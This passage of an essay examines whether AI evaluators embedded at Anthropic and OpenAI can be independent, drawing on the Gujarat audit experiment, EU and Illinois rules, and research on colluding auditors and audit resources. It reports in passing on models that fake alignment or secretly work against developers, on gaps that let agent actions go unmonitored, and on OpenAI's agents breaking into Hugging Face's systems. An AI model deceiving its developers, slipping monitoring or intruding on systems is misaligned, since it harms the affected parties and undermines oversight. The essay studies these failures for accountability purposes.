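The measurements stop in mid-2011, about six months after the final audits, so they can't show whether auditors would have stayed honest for ten years, with more time for factories to find ways around the system. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The experiment does show that certified auditors who had legal duties and could lose their licences still gave clients the reports they wanted, and that many stopped when the incentives changed.

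### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that build leading AI models also choose most of their own auditors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Such evaluators are called embedded because they work inside the company. Both companies also agreed to independent assessment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

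Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company looks for evaluators who know how evaluations can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also shouldn't own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR employees as they would with colleagues. METR keeps this team's work separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

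METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs approval to publish, according to Reuters. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work of another evaluator, Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). That sum isn't a fee, but Accenture is evidently planning on a long relationship with Anthropic, which a harsh report could put at risk.

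OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme that gives four organisations separate tasks. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

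thezvi also mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which speaks for its independence. But a rule about fees would not have covered a conflict of that kind.

The table compares these arrangements with Gujarat. "Unclear" marks points that press coverage and the quoted terms leave open.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
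| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves the team's members |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Unclear | Unclear |
| What the auditor can see | The factory and its emissions, on scheduled visits | The same | Nearly what Anthropic's risk teams see | What the two sides agree for each task |
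| Unannounced checks | None that auditors knew of | Back-checks of 20% of readings | None reported | None reported |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Normally nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody reported | Nobody reported |
| Who can redact or delay the report | Unclear, but the regulator receives it | The same | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly; delays unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

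Some delay before publication is reasonable, because publishing a security flaw before anyone has repaired it would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's principles for assessors is that companies get time to fix problems before publication. The public still needs to know how long a delay can last and who decides when it ends.

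The lack of back-checks on AI evaluators is the bigger gap. In Gujarat, everyone suspected that the audits were bad, but only repeated measurements showed how bad. Nobody has published a similar measurement for AI evaluators, so there is no good evidence on whether they shade their reports.

Back-checks should be easier for AI than for factories in one way, because a company can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, whereas last week's wastewater has already flowed away. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the tests on the stored version, without the first team knowing in advance which ones. The second team would need much the same access as the first, though, and companies are reluctant to give this even once.

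### What insiders find and what readers can check

Embedded evaluators can find things that are nearly impossible to see from outside. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal system for monitoring AI agents. In three weeks they found several flaws that could have let agents' actions go unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An auditor with only the public version of ChatGPT could not have examined that system.

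Embedded teams can also work earlier and faster, because they can watch a model during training and ask the engineers who built it what an odd result means. Outside auditors usually receive a model shortly before its release, when the company has already paid to develop it and announced a date.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report from the summer review, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose where it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not verified this.

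METR used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of an earlier period, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. A committee of British MPs asked about the redactions in METR's report. In her reply of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing information because it could help competitors. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

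Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a company trying to reassure people would be unlikely to invent this finding. But the MPs have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating how much its conclusions depend on the redacted information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

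Even deep access is of limited use without time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. One researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. So the researchers were working partly from summaries they had little time to check.

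### The cost of depending on the host

An embedded evaluator who offends the company may not get invited back. The evaluator also has to bargain with the company over terms. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this account didn't fairly describe all its discussions, and its position seems to have softened within days. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. One idea under discussion was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage employees from telling them anything awkward.

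Letting a company choose its auditor can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose half the available auditors are strict and half are lenient. A company picks one at random whenever it has a vacancy, replaces a strict one after a year and keeps a lenient one. The chance that its auditor is lenient will be 50% in the first year, 75% in the second and about 94% in the fourth. In Gujarat, the same firms changed their reports depending on who paid them, so a company that chooses its auditor may benefit both from keeping a lenient one and from the auditor changing its reports in the company's favour.

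*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, mainly because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably exclude METR from auditing Anthropic.

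That standard may be hard to meet in a field this small. People who can competently evaluate a leading AI model have often worked or studied with the people who build them. Excluding them all would leave auditors who are independent but don't know where to look. A better response is to disclose the ties and have someone without them repeat part of the work. Gyges is more convincing about access, because an evaluator whom the company can remove at will has less freedom than one with a fixed term.

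Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking law at the University of Wyoming, objects that bank examiners have state authority. They can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it, while Anthropic's evaluators can only investigate and report. She says that if AI companies choose the evaluators, limit what they see and can ignore the results, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports her comments to CNBC. Hill also concedes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

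On present evidence, embedded evaluators are good at finding problems but less good at reassuring the public that there are none. When METR reports a flaw in a system its host controls, the host's influence gives readers little reason to doubt the finding. A clean report is less informative because readers can't tell how much the scope, the redactions or METR's wish to be invited back shaped it.

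The reforms from Gujarat would help, but not all of them transfer easily. A central fund is the simplest to copy, and Anthropic says it would prefer one. Random assignment worked with 34 to 42 audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI model in depth. Some of these organisations specialise, so random assignment could send a biosecurity expert to examine a training run. A public body could still choose between suitable evaluators and guarantee each one a term that the company can't cut short.

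### Who appoints the auditor under the law

In the European Union, a public authority can now choose who audits an AI model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

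This solves the selection problem, because the company has no say in who evaluates its model. But the Commission uses this power case by case, when a company's documents leave doubt about whether it is following the law or when a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. It doesn't audit every provider each year. It also has to find experts with the necessary skills, many of whom already work for or with the companies.

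Illinois will instead require large developers of leading AI models to get an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in any US state. Companies that are legally required to get an audit normally hire the auditor themselves, as employers in New York City do for bias audits of hiring tools. Unless Illinois arranges something else, its audits will probably start out like Gujarat's old system, in which the law required auditors to be independent but factories chose and paid them. The state has until 2028 to add back-checks, which it could do without taking over the hiring.

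Neither power would necessarily have led to a better investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The EU's power to evaluate models began in August, after the July breach. Goyal and colleagues point out that California didn't require a report of the breach either, because its law defines reportable incidents narrowly.

### When some of the auditors are in on it

Another way to avoid relying on one compromised auditor is to use many. Hospitals, employers and charities could each test a language model on their own cases and combine the results. They would share only totals, because the cases are confidential. But then they couldn't check one another's work, and an auditor secretly helping the provider could make up its totals.

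In an invented example, honest auditors test a model on 1,000 comments about Christians and 1,000 about Muslims. The model flags 10% of the comments about Christians and 33% of those about Muslims as toxic, a gap of 23 percentage points. A dishonest auditor then claims to have tested another 2,000 comments about Muslims, none of which the model flagged. The combined rate for Muslims falls to 330 in 3,000, or 11%, and the gap shrinks to 1 percentage point.

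Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with a real model and a similar gap. With 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make the model appear fair, and a third pushed the gap slightly past zero. Some honest auditors also had very unusual sets of comments, so the false totals didn't stand out, and throwing out extreme results would have removed honest data that the audit needed.

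Their remedy is to divide the audit into rounds and compare each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones. Every auditor tests the same fixed number of cases in each round, so no one can claim to have tested 2,000. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same collection of cases, so the results stay fairly steady. A dishonest auditor who wants to bring the gap to exactly zero has to keep adjusting their report to match what the others report. The method gives less weight to auditors whose reports shift in this way.

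In tests on two datasets, this defence reduced the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Models close to the permitted limit were harder to judge, because a small false shift can change the verdict.

The method assumes that each dishonest auditor works alone, but a provider that had corrupted several auditors could easily tell them what to report. It also assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditors' questions from ordinary use. Back-checks would depend less on such assumptions. A trusted body could visit a few auditors at random, under a duty of confidentiality, and rerun some of their cases. The auditors would have to let one party see private data, which Biswas and colleagues wanted to avoid.

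### How much access, data and computing power

An honest auditor also needs adequate resources. AI companies and evaluators mostly argue about access to the model, but Goyal and colleagues studied how access trades off against the number of questions an auditor can ask and the computing power available to analyse the answers.

They did this by training small neural networks as auditors and giving them different amounts of each resource. Access ranged from the model's answers alone to its hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between the input and the answer. They varied computing power by changing the size of the auditing network. The networks had three tasks.

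| Task | Models audited | Questions | What helped most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More questions and computing power |
| Detect an answer that the model gave to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer; more questions and computing power helped modestly |

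The first result makes sense because a fairness gap depends on the people as well as the model, so an auditor who can see the model's internals still needs to know the characteristics of real applicants. If the auditor tests 100 people from each group and the model approves about half of them, the standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 from each group, it is about 2.

The second task resembles the bank that sends an auditor false answers. The model's early layers still carry a lot of information about the input, so an auditor can use them to detect that the model was responding to something else. This works only if the company passes on the internal signals the model actually produced. If the auditor just receives a file of numbers from the company, that file also has to be verified.

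For detecting lies, most of the benefit of looking inside the model came from access to the hidden layer nearest the answer. Deeper access didn't always help the auditing network detect kinds of lie it hadn't seen in training, but more computing power helped. This matters because an auditor can't collect examples of every lie in advance.

These results don't show what resources an audit of a system such as ChatGPT would need. Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and the largest auditing network had only 200,000 parameters. The researchers also needed the right answers to train the networks, and a real auditor usually doesn't have them. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources. None of the tasks involved an agent that works for hours. A single test of such an agent can be expensive and take a person a long time to review.

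The results are more useful in negotiations over access. If a company refuses to open up its model for a fairness audit, the auditor can reasonably ask to put more questions to the model and to get more data instead. That would be a poor trade in an audit meant to catch false answers, because the experiment suggests extra questions can't make up for a lack of access.
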